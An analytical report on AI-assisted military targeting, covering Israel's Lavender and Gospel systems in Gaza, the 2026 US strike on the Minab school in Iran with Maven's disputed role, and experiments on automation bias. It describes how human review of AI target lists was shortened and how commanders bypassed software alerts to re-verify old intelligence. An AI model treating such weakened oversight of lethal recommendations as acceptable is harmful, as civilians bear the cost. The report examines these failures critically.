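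Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that Gospel recommended attacks on private homes where suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad lived (*'A mass assassination factory'*, November 2023). Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that the system generated 100 new targets a day in the 2021 war, whereas the military had previously created about 50 a year in Gaza. His figures don't show how many of the 100 were sound.

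According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), the Lavender system learns the characteristics of known militants, looks for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gives nearly everyone a score from 1 to 100. The Washington Post's sources said that being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise the score, as could frequent changes of phone number or address. Changes of number or address are risky signs to use in this war. By late November 2023 the fighting had displaced about 1.7 million people, who had changed address for reasons unrelated to Hamas. It isn't publicly known whether the engineers corrected for that.

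Officers set a threshold, and people who score above it become potential targets. Other programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", track these people's phones and alert an officer when one of them enters the family home. A human can intervene when a name is flagged, when staff estimate how many civilians are in the house, and when a commander decides whether to approve the strike.

### What six intelligence officers described

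The Lavender article is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with these systems during the war. They said the army at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found it was right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the system had picked someone.

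Four of the officers said Lavender had marked some 37,000 people, most of them as junior militants. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said this was the peak and that the number changed whenever the threshold did. The figure counts potential targets, so it doesn't show how many of them the army attacked.

The 20-second figure also comes from B., who described spending about that long on each target and handling dozens a day. Reviewers at this stage checked only whether the target was a man, often by listening to a voice, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B. claimed to have had "zero added value as a human" in this check. A separate review of expected civilian deaths followed, so the 20 seconds covers only the identity check.

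That check would reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son or brother, which B. described as the source of most of Lavender's mistakes.

The officers' accounts don't fully agree on timing. If the army approved the lists about two weeks into the war, that is hard to reconcile with the memory of another officer, E., that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two. A third source said that everyone Lavender had marked went into the tracking programs only some weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. The sources may have confused dates from a chaotic month, but the timing determines how many strikes could have relied on a 20-second check, and nobody has published that number.

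### What could the sample show?

A random sample can reasonably estimate the share of correct entries on such a list. The officers said only that staff checked "several hundred" people. Assuming they checked 300 and found 270 correct, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 3.4 percentage points. The sample was large enough for the army to know roughly what error rate it was accepting.

But the result depends on what the checkers counted as correct. The magazine describes the 90 per cent in one passage as accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", and in another it describes the remaining 10 per cent as people outside Hamas's military wing. These standards differ because Hamas also ran Gaza's government and employed police officers and civil defence workers. If, for example, 30 of the 270 correct results were such employees, counting only members of the military wing would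 lower precision from 90 to 80 per cent.

The checkers may have used the looser standard. A source who had worked with the data science team said the training data for "Hamas operative" included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry. If the checkers used the same definition, they would have marked the misidentification of such people as correct.

The sample also covered only one threshold at one time. If 90 per cent of the 37,000 had been militants, Lavender would have found 33,300 militants, but Israel estimated at the time that Hamas had about 30,000 members. Members of Islamic Jihad could make up the difference, but only if Lavender had found nearly every militant in Gaza. It seems more likely that precision was lower when the list was longest, or that the definition of a militant had widened.

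The check also could not establish whether a correctly identified militant would be at home when the bomb fell, or who would be with him. The officers said that strikes sometimes hit houses the target had already left, because nobody had verified his location in real time. A 10 per cent error rate in Lavender's list therefore does not measure the error rate for strikes.

### The Israeli military's reply

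In an April 2024 statement to The Guardian, the IDF denied using AI that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of operatives whom forces could attack.

A longer account by the IDF (2024), updated in October 2026, describes the required checks. An analyst must independently examine the basis for a suggestion from Gospel, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. Neither Gospel nor Lavender may be the sole basis for identifying a target. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an assessment of the military advantage and civilian harm expected from that attack.

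The evidence favours the officers' account that the software predicts who is a militant, despite the denial. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, "Col. Yoav", who commanded the data science and AI centre of the signals intelligence unit 8200, described a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", the colonel said, while stressing that humans took the decisions. The magazine's quotations from the lecture don't name Lavender, but three people familiar with the systems told The Washington Post that Lavender scored people on how likely they were to be militants.

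The military's account of the required checks is harder to assess because it describes rules, while the officers described practice. Both could be accurate if units ignored the rules, and even a 20-second approval could formally count as identification by an analyst. However, the military also denies the officers' central claim, that the army had authorised them to skip the examination. It has not published review times, rejection rates or the sample, any of which would be better evidence than a description of the procedure.

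Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) says the Israeli military doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The dispute is about how well people then reviewed those targets.

### How far did The Washington Post confirm the account?

The Washington Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and obtained some documents, gives a more varied account than +972 Magazine. It reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock in the early days of the war, and that they took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender.

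But two people said that the military had reduced the human-derived intelligence required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division had sometimes attacked people without any corroboration, and another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target be male. That person thought halving the work was acceptable in wartime, but complained that "they sometimes cut all the work."

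These accounts support the claim that some checks were very short, but not that this was the norm. How much support they add is uncertain, because both publications relied on anonymous sources from a small community and may have spoken to some of the same people.

By a rough estimate, the centre seems to have had enough staff to check each person more seriously over a few weeks. If each of the 300 soldiers worked eight hours a day, the centre had 2,400 working hours daily. Half an hour on each of 37,000 people would take 18,500 hours, or about eight days of the whole centre's time, and longer in practice because the soldiers had other work. One of +972 Magazine's sources defended the short checks by saying that a junior militant wasn't worth an officer's time, which suggests that keeping them short was a choice about priorities.

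A later reviewer may not have known that a target needed extra scrutiny. Former officials told The Washington Post that reports to senior commanders didn't distinguish between findings from algorithms and findings from human analysts. An analyst could click through to the underlying information, but one former official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports knew which findings came from algorithms. This was a problem because some inputs were weak. An internal audit had found that software for processing Arabic misinterpreted important slang. Hamas members used the word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and the software couldn't distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit.

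The military told the newspaper that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage" and made the human-led process more accurate. Better data may have prevented some wrong strikes, but the military gave no figures.

### The dispute in 2026

The argument resumed in September 2026 with the documentary *NAZA*, named after the Israeli military's acronym for collateral damage. The Guardian produced the film, which draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, present the film as showing that the killing of civilians was calculated and intentional. More witnesses strengthen the case, but the film doesn't independently confirm the Lavender article, because Yuval Abraham also wrote that article.

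Much of the public response has concerned a claim that the military approved a strike expected to kill 500 civilians. Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026) reports that the military called this completely false and said nobody could independently verify the witness's service or role. In *Israeli Air Force pilot rejects NAZA claim*, Eichner (2026) quotes an air force colonel who said that every stage of planning included assessments of the risk to civilians. Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *‘The film distorts reality’* that the military's chief legal officer, Major General Itai Ofir, also rejected the film's allegations in November and described continuing investigations into the war.

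The colonel's description and the officers' complaint about Lavender could both be accurate, because a pilot or planner can carefully assess the danger to neighbours while relying on someone else's assurance that the man in the house is a militant.

### Were the checks really that short?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the well-known early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They make both points in a footnote to an experiment on American cadets, citing The Washington Post, and have no data of their own from Gaza.

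The Washington Post reported checks lasting from three minutes to five hours, which shows that checks lasting seconds were not universal. But the same article reports strikes without corroboration and checks that only confirmed the target was male, so it is too strong to call the claim of seconds-long checks "likely incorrect". The fairest reading is that some soldiers sometimes checked some of Lavender's targets for only seconds, and that nobody outside the military knows how many.

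Kahn and colleagues make a stronger case about the commanders, and +972 Magazine's own sources support it. According to the officers, the army measured the error rate, accepted it for junior militants and then stopped requiring a fuller check. If that is right, the review was short because of the confidence level commanders had chosen, and the two explanations are compatible.

It also means automation bias may explain less of the problem than people often assume. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* lists it among the likely reasons for hurried review, and B. described growing reliance on a system that was usually right. But a soldier who skips a check because the protocol doesn't require it isn't necessarily misjudging the software. Training that soldier to be more sceptical would achieve little if the protocol stayed the same.

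### The model, the threshold, the permitted deaths and the homes

Lavender's mistakes only partly determined how many civilians died in these strikes. Commanders also chose how high a score had to be for someone to be marked as a target, how many civilian deaths to accept and whether to attack people at home.

The table uses invented numbers to separate these effects. The starting case assumes 1,000 strikes on homes, with 10 per cent of the people on the target list wrongly marked. Each strike kills its target and an average of five other people. Everyone wrongly marked is a civilian, and so are all the other people killed.

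| What changes | Strikes | Wrongly marked people killed | Other civilians killed | All civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,100 |
| The model makes no mistakes | 900 | 0 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| A lower threshold doubles the strikes, and 20% of targets are wrong | 2,000 | 400 | 10,000 | 10,400 |
| A stricter limit cuts other deaths to one per strike | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
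| Strikes away from homes kill 0.2 others on average | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 300 |

With these numbers, a perfect model would reduce civilian deaths by about 12 per cent, and the stricter limit would reduce them by 78 per cent. The real averages are unknown, and a stricter limit would also prevent some strikes. But whenever several bystanders die with each target, improving the target list can prevent only a small part of the harm.

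The testimony suggests that the threshold moved with demand. B. said that on days without enough targets the army attacked at a lower threshold, because superiors kept shouting for more. The system then began to bring up police officers and civil defence workers. The opinion article *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) repeats an Israeli newspaper's account of similar pressure at the top. Two days into the war, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly asked why the air force had struck only 1,500 targets rather than 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets. RUSI's commentary warns that a low threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate, and argues that human involvement may matter most when the threshold is set. That seems right, since a single decision to lower it can add thousands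 of names that reviewers can only remove one at a time.

Two of the officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told The Washington Post that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant. The military denies setting such limits by category and says it assesses every strike individually.

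B.'s account of how the limit changed is some of the best evidence of its effect. B. recalled that the limit fell to five after about a week, which made attacks "really difficult" because a whole family at home would exceed it, and that the army then raised it again. If this is accurate, the limit stopped strikes that a name on Lavender's list would otherwise have allowed.

A limit protects people only if the count of those present is accurate. A soldier told The Washington Post that one unit assessed about 50 buildings in northern Gaza using software that estimated how many people were still in a district from the phones connecting to a nearby tower. The software divided that estimate by the number who normally lived there, and a result of 25 per cent or less meant the building could be passed to a commander. For example, if 10,000 people normally live in a district and the tower picks up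 2,000 phones, the result is 20 per cent, which is below the threshold. But if only half the people present have a working phone, 4,000 are there and the true figure is 40 per cent. Even a correct average for the district wouldn't show whether a family had stayed in a particular building.

Human Rights Watch (2024) warned that such tools could lead commanders to wrongly conclude that few or no civilians were present, because Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza and many people couldn't charge their phones. The soldier said that without AI the military might have phoned residents to ask whether they were home, which would have been slower but more accurate.

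The officers said the army attacked junior militants at home because the surveillance systems could easily link each person to a family house. Three of the sources said the army used only unguided bombs on these targets, to save expensive ones, and that these strikes often destroyed the whole building. The IDF replied that a clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided. It also rejected the claim of a policy "to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes," which is not a denial that it attacked militants at home.

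The software still mattered because it made these decisions practical. B. said Israel hadn't routinely tracked junior militants before the war. Without an automated list, the army could have declared all of them targets but would have struggled to find them.

### Why can't the death toll reveal the AI's share?

Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, according to Ben Daniel, who also cites reports that Israeli military officials had accepted a figure of around 70,000. The ministry's total doesn't separate civilians from fighters. No public record links each death to a strike and each strike to the software used to nominate its target.

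Many deaths were unrelated to Lavender. The military said it attacked 2,687 targets in the first five days, of which 1,329 were what it called power targets, mainly high-rises and public buildings. The army reportedly approved Lavender's lists only after that. Later deaths include people killed by ground troops and artillery, and in strikes on tunnels and launchers. The six officers agreed to some extent with the military that Hamas's placement of tunnels and other assets among civilians raised the toll.

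Ben Daniel argues that Israel couldn't have killed on this scale without AI. This is plausible for attacks on the homes of thousands of junior militants, but less convincing for the first days, when the air force could work through targets it had prepared before the war. Nobody can calculate how much AI added to the death toll without knowing what the army would have bombed if the software had produced fewer targets. The army might have stopped bombing or hit more high-rises.

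A high proportion of civilians among the dead doesn't show that Lavender was inaccurate. One officer gave the example of a house with one Hamas member and ten civilians. If Lavender identifies him correctly and the bomb kills everyone, ten of the eleven dead are civilians. If the man was wrongly marked but the army records him as a militant, it will count the mistake as a success in its statistics.

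## What went wrong in the strike on the Minab school?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. Unlike the testimony from Gaza, which describes a routine, the evidence here concerns a single error that officials and reporters have reconstructed almost step by step.

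A surviving teacher quoted by Airwars (2026) said the first missile hit at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. The school had already announced that it was closing because of the war, but many parents said they had half an hour or less to collect their children. A Red Crescent doctor said staff moved some pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit that area too. Iran's education ministry counted three strikes on the school, as did Just Security in a reconstruction.

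The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. An unfinished US military investigation reached that conclusion within two weeks, according to officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026). The newspaper also verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next door, and only the United States uses Tomahawks in this war. Amnesty International (2026) found that the attack directly hit the school and 12 other structures in the IRGC compound, which suggests that planners had chosen the school building as one of a set of targets. These direct hits also count against President Donald Trump's initial claim that inaccurate Iranian munitions were to blame.

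### How many people died?

The best-documented count is from Airwars, whose record, updated in October 2026, names at least 157 dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Early Iranian figures were higher. The New York Times reported in March that Iranian officials put the toll at 175 or more. In July, a CNN report by Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, still gave Iranian state media's figure of 168 children and 14 adults.

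In April the prosecutor of Minab County reduced the death toll from 168 to 156, according to Airwars. The 156 were 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Iranian state media's figure of 168 children therefore probably confuses the early total with the number of children. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) quotes a breakdown from the Iranian judiciary's news agency of 66 boys and 54 girls, which matches the prosecutor's count of 120 students. Counting was difficult in the first days, when rescuers could not identify about 40 per cent of the bodies.

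YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission counted a toll of at least 156, while EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives the mission's figure as 157.

### How did a school stay on the target list?

The school building once belonged to the base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, and images from three years later show a fence between the school and the base, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and identifies an outdoor play area in Google Earth images from as early as 2017. The New York Times also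 found that the watchtowers were gone, a sports field had been painted on the asphalt, and the walls had been painted blue and pink. It isn't clear exactly when the school opened, so the record that listed the building as military may well have been correct when an analyst first wrote it.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs the main US target database, did not correct that record. People briefed on the investigation told The New York Times that the agency's data still labelled the school building a military target when Central Command received it, and that officers there used the data to create the coordinates for the strike. In March investigators did not yet know whether the agency had newer information elsewhere. Neglect is a plausible explanation, because Iran's navy had never been one of the agency's main priorities, which were Iran's missiles, China and North Korea.

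At least one analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. A source told CNN that a surveillance tool picked up the changes and that the findings never reached the database. The two accounts probably describe the same entry, but it is unclear whether a person or a program detected the school first.

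The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. An analyst's careful work could therefore never reach the people choosing targets.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the target was seven years old. If so, the age of the images can't fully explain the mistake, because images from 2019 would already have shown the fence, the separate entrances and the play area. Either nobody compared the imagery with the label, or somebody did and missed the signs of a school. Military bases also have walls and sports fields, so a quick look might not have revealed the error. Albergotti says an internet search would have, citing a Reuters finding that the school appeared in Iranian business listings.

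### Why did the last checks fail?

CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's software for developing targets had alerts for users to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed them. Two sources told CNN that the commanders did this for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets for the start of the war. According to Common Dreams, the commanders had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list "needed to be re-vetted".

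As far as is publicly known, these warnings were about the age of the intelligence and did not mention a school. How serious it was to ignore them depends partly on how many targets had one. If 20 targets in 1,000 had a warning, staff could have rechecked all 20 in a day or two. If 800 had one, the warning would have done little to single out Minab, and rechecking them all might have delayed the attack. A number that high is realistic, because American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. But that many warnings would also have been a reason to doubt the whole target list.

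The CNN account makes haste a more likely cause than it seemed in the spring, when the reported cause was an outdated record. Skipping re-verification to have a list ready is what critics of fast targeting fear. The pressure seems to have come at the end, when staff had to finalise many old targets at once.

Other people should also have caught the mistake. When the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Albergotti's sources said that military lawyers scrutinise Central Command's standing target list, and that human reviewers would have rechecked the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If those reviewers noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for computer-vision software to compare older and newer images pixel by pixel. This process is weak because the tool best suited to finding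 a new wall is used only after a person suspects a problem. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

Reviewers may also have checked the site as a whole rather than each building. The compound next to the school was an IRGC base, so a reviewer who checked only whether the IRGC used the site would have correctly answered yes and missed the error, which concerned one building at the compound's edge.

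It is also unclear whether Central Command asked intelligence agencies for the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's founding director, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a dying career field and recalled that by 2017 it was hard to find people for the work.

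### What difference did the cuts to civilian-harm staff make?

In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to dismantle most of its civilian-harm programme. The most detailed account of the effect is a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The programme lost roughly 90 per cent of its staff, leaving fewer than 20 people working on it across the department. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Erfan's newsletter is openly hostile to the administration, so its framing needs more caution than the figures it takes from Bloomberg.

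One person could not have properly checked the first day's 1,000 targets. At ten minutes per target, the work would take about 167 hours, or four working weeks. Ten people could finish it in just over two working days.

It is harder to say whether a full team would have found the school. A team that relied on the DIA's record would probably have missed it. But Human Rights Watch (2026) lists teams that advised on the civilian environment and the use of several intelligence sources among the safeguards US forces had introduced in recent years. Such teams have a reason to look for schools and clinics near a target, and public maps and listings would have been an obvious place to start. The cuts therefore probably made it less likely that anyone would catch the mistake, though nobody has shown that the old team would have examined every building on the list for the first day.

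### Was AI to blame?

There are three main accounts of AI's role, and they rest on quite different evidence.

In March, former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame, specifically the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists. Much of what they described was how the process normally works, which is why the article says what reviewers "would have" done. The New York Times had better evidence for a similar conclusion, because its sources knew about the investigation. Investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were responsible, and officials thought this unlikely.

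A similar error happened before such software existed. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used old maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting airstrike killed three people. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin".

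This account explains well how the wrong label arose, but it doesn't explain why the final review didn't catch it or whether software had changed how people did that review. Both articles appeared within three weeks of the strike, before the investigators submitted their report. Albergotti's view that AI would have been unlikely to make this error is only partly convincing. Software that compared satellite images might well have found the new wall, but software that relied on the DIA's record would have repeated the mistake.

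Bloomberg published the second account in September, citing officials involved in the unpublished Pentagon review. According to Erfan's summary, over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts. Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it didn't. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI, is a stronger claim than the article makes.

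EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the site as a target. This could mean that Maven proposed the building after analysing new data, which would be a serious failure of the software. Maven might instead have taken an old entry from Central Command's list and ranked it highly, which would have spread an existing error. Or it might only have matched a missile to a target that people had already chosen.

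Bloomberg's sources probably knew more about the final review than the people who spoke in March, and they spoke after the investigators had done most of their work. But they are anonymous, and an official whose command made mistakes may be glad to put some of the blame on Maven. Their account also doesn't explain why staff expected Maven to detect bad intelligence. The manufacturer may have promised that it would, a trainer may have said so, or the staff may have assumed it.

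The third account came from Palantir, which told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It is plausible that others maintain the database, but Palantir has a strong commercial interest in avoiding blame, and the records that could test its claim are not public. Its statement also doesn't settle whether Maven recommended the school, or whether the screen showed users how old the record was.

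After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Erfan treats this as fixing the fault that contributed to the deaths. The addition makes it likely that Maven had no adequate check of this kind in February, and that the staff who relied on one were mistaken. It isn't an admission of fault, because a company can add a safeguard after an accident it did not cause.

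The reports from Bloomberg and CNN seem to contradict each other, since Maven raised no alarm in one and commanders bypassed alarms in the other. Both could be right if the alerts appeared in the software where analysts build target files but did not carry over into Maven, though this is a guess. In that case, someone working in Maven could have taken the absence of an alert as a sign that the file was sound, which is a form of automation bias.

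Maven very probably handled the target at some point, because *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that the system supported almost all American strikes in Iran. "Supported" may mean only that someone used Maven to send coordinates. The evidence on Claude is even weaker, and nothing public connects it to the school. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested around 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times wrote that Claude doesn't directly create targets.

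Most likely, people left a wrong label in the database long before the war, and reliance on Maven was one of several reasons nobody caught it in the last days before the strike. Several separate news investigations support the claim about the label, but the claim about Maven depends mainly on Bloomberg's. There is no public evidence that an image-recognition model mistook the school for a barracks. Former officials told O'Connor in November that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, while people may have been unable to keep up. That fits the evidence from Minab, because a program that passes on a wrong label from its database is working as programmed.

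David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is almost certainly right, but the dispute is about what that person had seen and how much they relied on the software.

### Has the United States published its inquiry?

It had not done so by 26 November 2026, almost nine months after the strike. But an American official told Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately of a hit on the school site.

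The formal investigation began in March and was to include interviews with everybody involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike, according to WYSU (2026). A general from outside Central Command led it and submitted a report in April, which Central Command has held since. In May its commander said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July lawmakers demanded the findings, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). That month a defence official told CNN that the investigation was still going on, and Trump said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the report had been almost complete for months.

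A US official defended the delay, telling Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers of mistakes. The long history of the database error makes that believable. But Central Command approved the strike and now controls the report about it, which is a poor arrangement whatever the reason for the delay. About two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account of what went wrong, which the Pentagon could provide without releasing sensitive details.

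The military also put off a standard intelligence review. After a strike, analysts carry out a battle damage assessment in up to three stages. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target. For Minab, staff finished both within a week. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all relevant images and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said commanders almost always order this stage after a noteworthy strike, but nobody had ordered it for Minab by early July.

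The US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, because the case needed people with no connection to the agencies involved. This concern is reasonable, since the DIA supplied the faulty record and would have been examining its own work. Cohen's sources replied that both reviews could have gone ahead together, and suspected that Pentagon leaders feared another embarrassing leak. In 2025 a third-stage DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. Hegseth was displeased with the agency's leadership, and its director was subsequently dismissed.

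The official's explanation doesn't account for the secrecy around the interviews. Central Command restricted them to a handful of officers, even though other commanders were still attacking Iran and could have learned from the mistakes. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, but outsiders can't compare the changes with the findings.

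The UN mission published its conclusions on 17 September. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States was behind the attacks on the school and a sports facility, and that both were war crimes, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). A criminal conviction requires a higher standard of proof, so YAC News overstates the finding when it writes in its headline that the investigators concluded the United States had committed war crimes. The mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, so it is hard to dismiss the mission as a defender of Tehran.

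The mission concluded that the missile had been aimed at the school, so it did not miss another target. That agrees with the American investigators' preliminary account, in which the target record was wrong. The mission's conclusion doesn't establish what Maven did, and EconoTimes still described AI's role as unresolved a month later.

### Which records would settle the question?

The necessary records probably exist, if Manson's sources are right that the software makes each step traceable.

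| Question | Records needed | What they could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Did software recommend the site? | Maven's log of when the building entered the strike list, where the entry came from and what ranking it received | Whether Maven proposed the building, ranked an old entry or only processed a target that people had chosen |
| Did anyone see contrary information? | The access history of the 2019 note, the edit history of the DIA's record, and the name and time attached to each dismissed alert | Who knew that the record was old, and whether anyone involved in the strike knew about the school |
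| How long did the review take? | The times at which each reviewer opened and approved the file, the images they opened, and their other approvals in the same hour | Whether the building received a separate check or passed through with many others |

The first log would need to include the software version and a copy of what users saw on screen. Without that copy, investigators could establish that Maven stored the date of the intelligence, but not whether a reviewer could have noticed it.

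The alert records for the whole target list would be more useful than those for Minab alone. If commanders postponed other targets with the same warning, investigators should ask why the strike on the school went ahead. If commanders dismissed every warning with a single order, the time a reviewer spent on the school would matter much less.

Review times also don't reliably show how carefully someone reviewed a file. A file may stay open for an hour while the reviewer does something else, and a careful reviewer may take only a minute to reject an obvious mistake. Investigators would have to compare the times with interviews, where they could ask each reviewer what they had looked at and what they had expected Maven to check for them.

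## Do operators trust the systems too much or too little?

Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence about the school in Minab, and it didn't. That sounds like too much trust in software, but air defence crews have made deadly mistakes both by trusting their systems too much and by trusting them too little.

In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and acted on their own wrong judgment. In 2003 Patriot air-defence crews relied on wrong classifications and, in two separate accidents, hit friendly aircraft, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of human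 and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The units' established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings by default made this worse.

These cases are weaker evidence of too much or too little trust than they seem. A sailor who misreads a display under stress doesn't necessarily distrust it, and a Patriot crew that keeps to its unit's default may have no opinion of the software. Accidents also can't show how common each mistake is, because the occasions when a crew rightly followed or overruled a machine rarely leave a record.

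Most of the public debate is about operators trusting AI too much. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists automation bias among the ways AI can degrade human judgment, and a declaration on military AI that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024 urges states to train personnel to guard against it. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, argues that legal and ethical scholars often assume people will defer to AI recommendations, without evidence from targeting and without considering algorithm aversion. A few experiments now make it possible to test that assumption.

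### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

In a 2024 study, Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, with some features hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each.

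In most rounds, a "team member" then offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The team member was described as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either having undergone "extensive testing and training" or still being in training. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right, so its accuracy did not depend on the description.

Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving advice. With only two possible answers, random advice would contradict participants about half the time, so they followed it in at most 46 per cent of disagreements.

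The best-known result comes from Horowitz and Kahn, who combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index of people's background in AI. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with some and 16 per cent for those with the most. They suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, while more knowledge makes them aware of its limits.

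The curve is weaker evidence than it seems. It counts changed answers the same way whether the advice was right or wrong, so a lower rate doesn't mean better judgment. Its top end is also based on few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. A further analysis is more informative. Among people who had done badly during practice, corrections made up about half of the relevant changes for those who knew little about AI and nearly 70 per cent for those who knew a lot. This suggests that knowledge helps people tell good advice from bad, though this analysis also included few experts.

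Self-confidence also affected how often people changed their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. People followed humans more than algorithms when both were well tested, but algorithms more than humans when both were half-trained.

### Did West Point cadets do better?

In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

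| What participants did | Cadets | Public | Rounds counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer to match wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% | All easier rounds with AI advice |
| The same, estimated with a statistical model | 8.3% | 18.2% | Easier rounds in which the AI advice was wrong |
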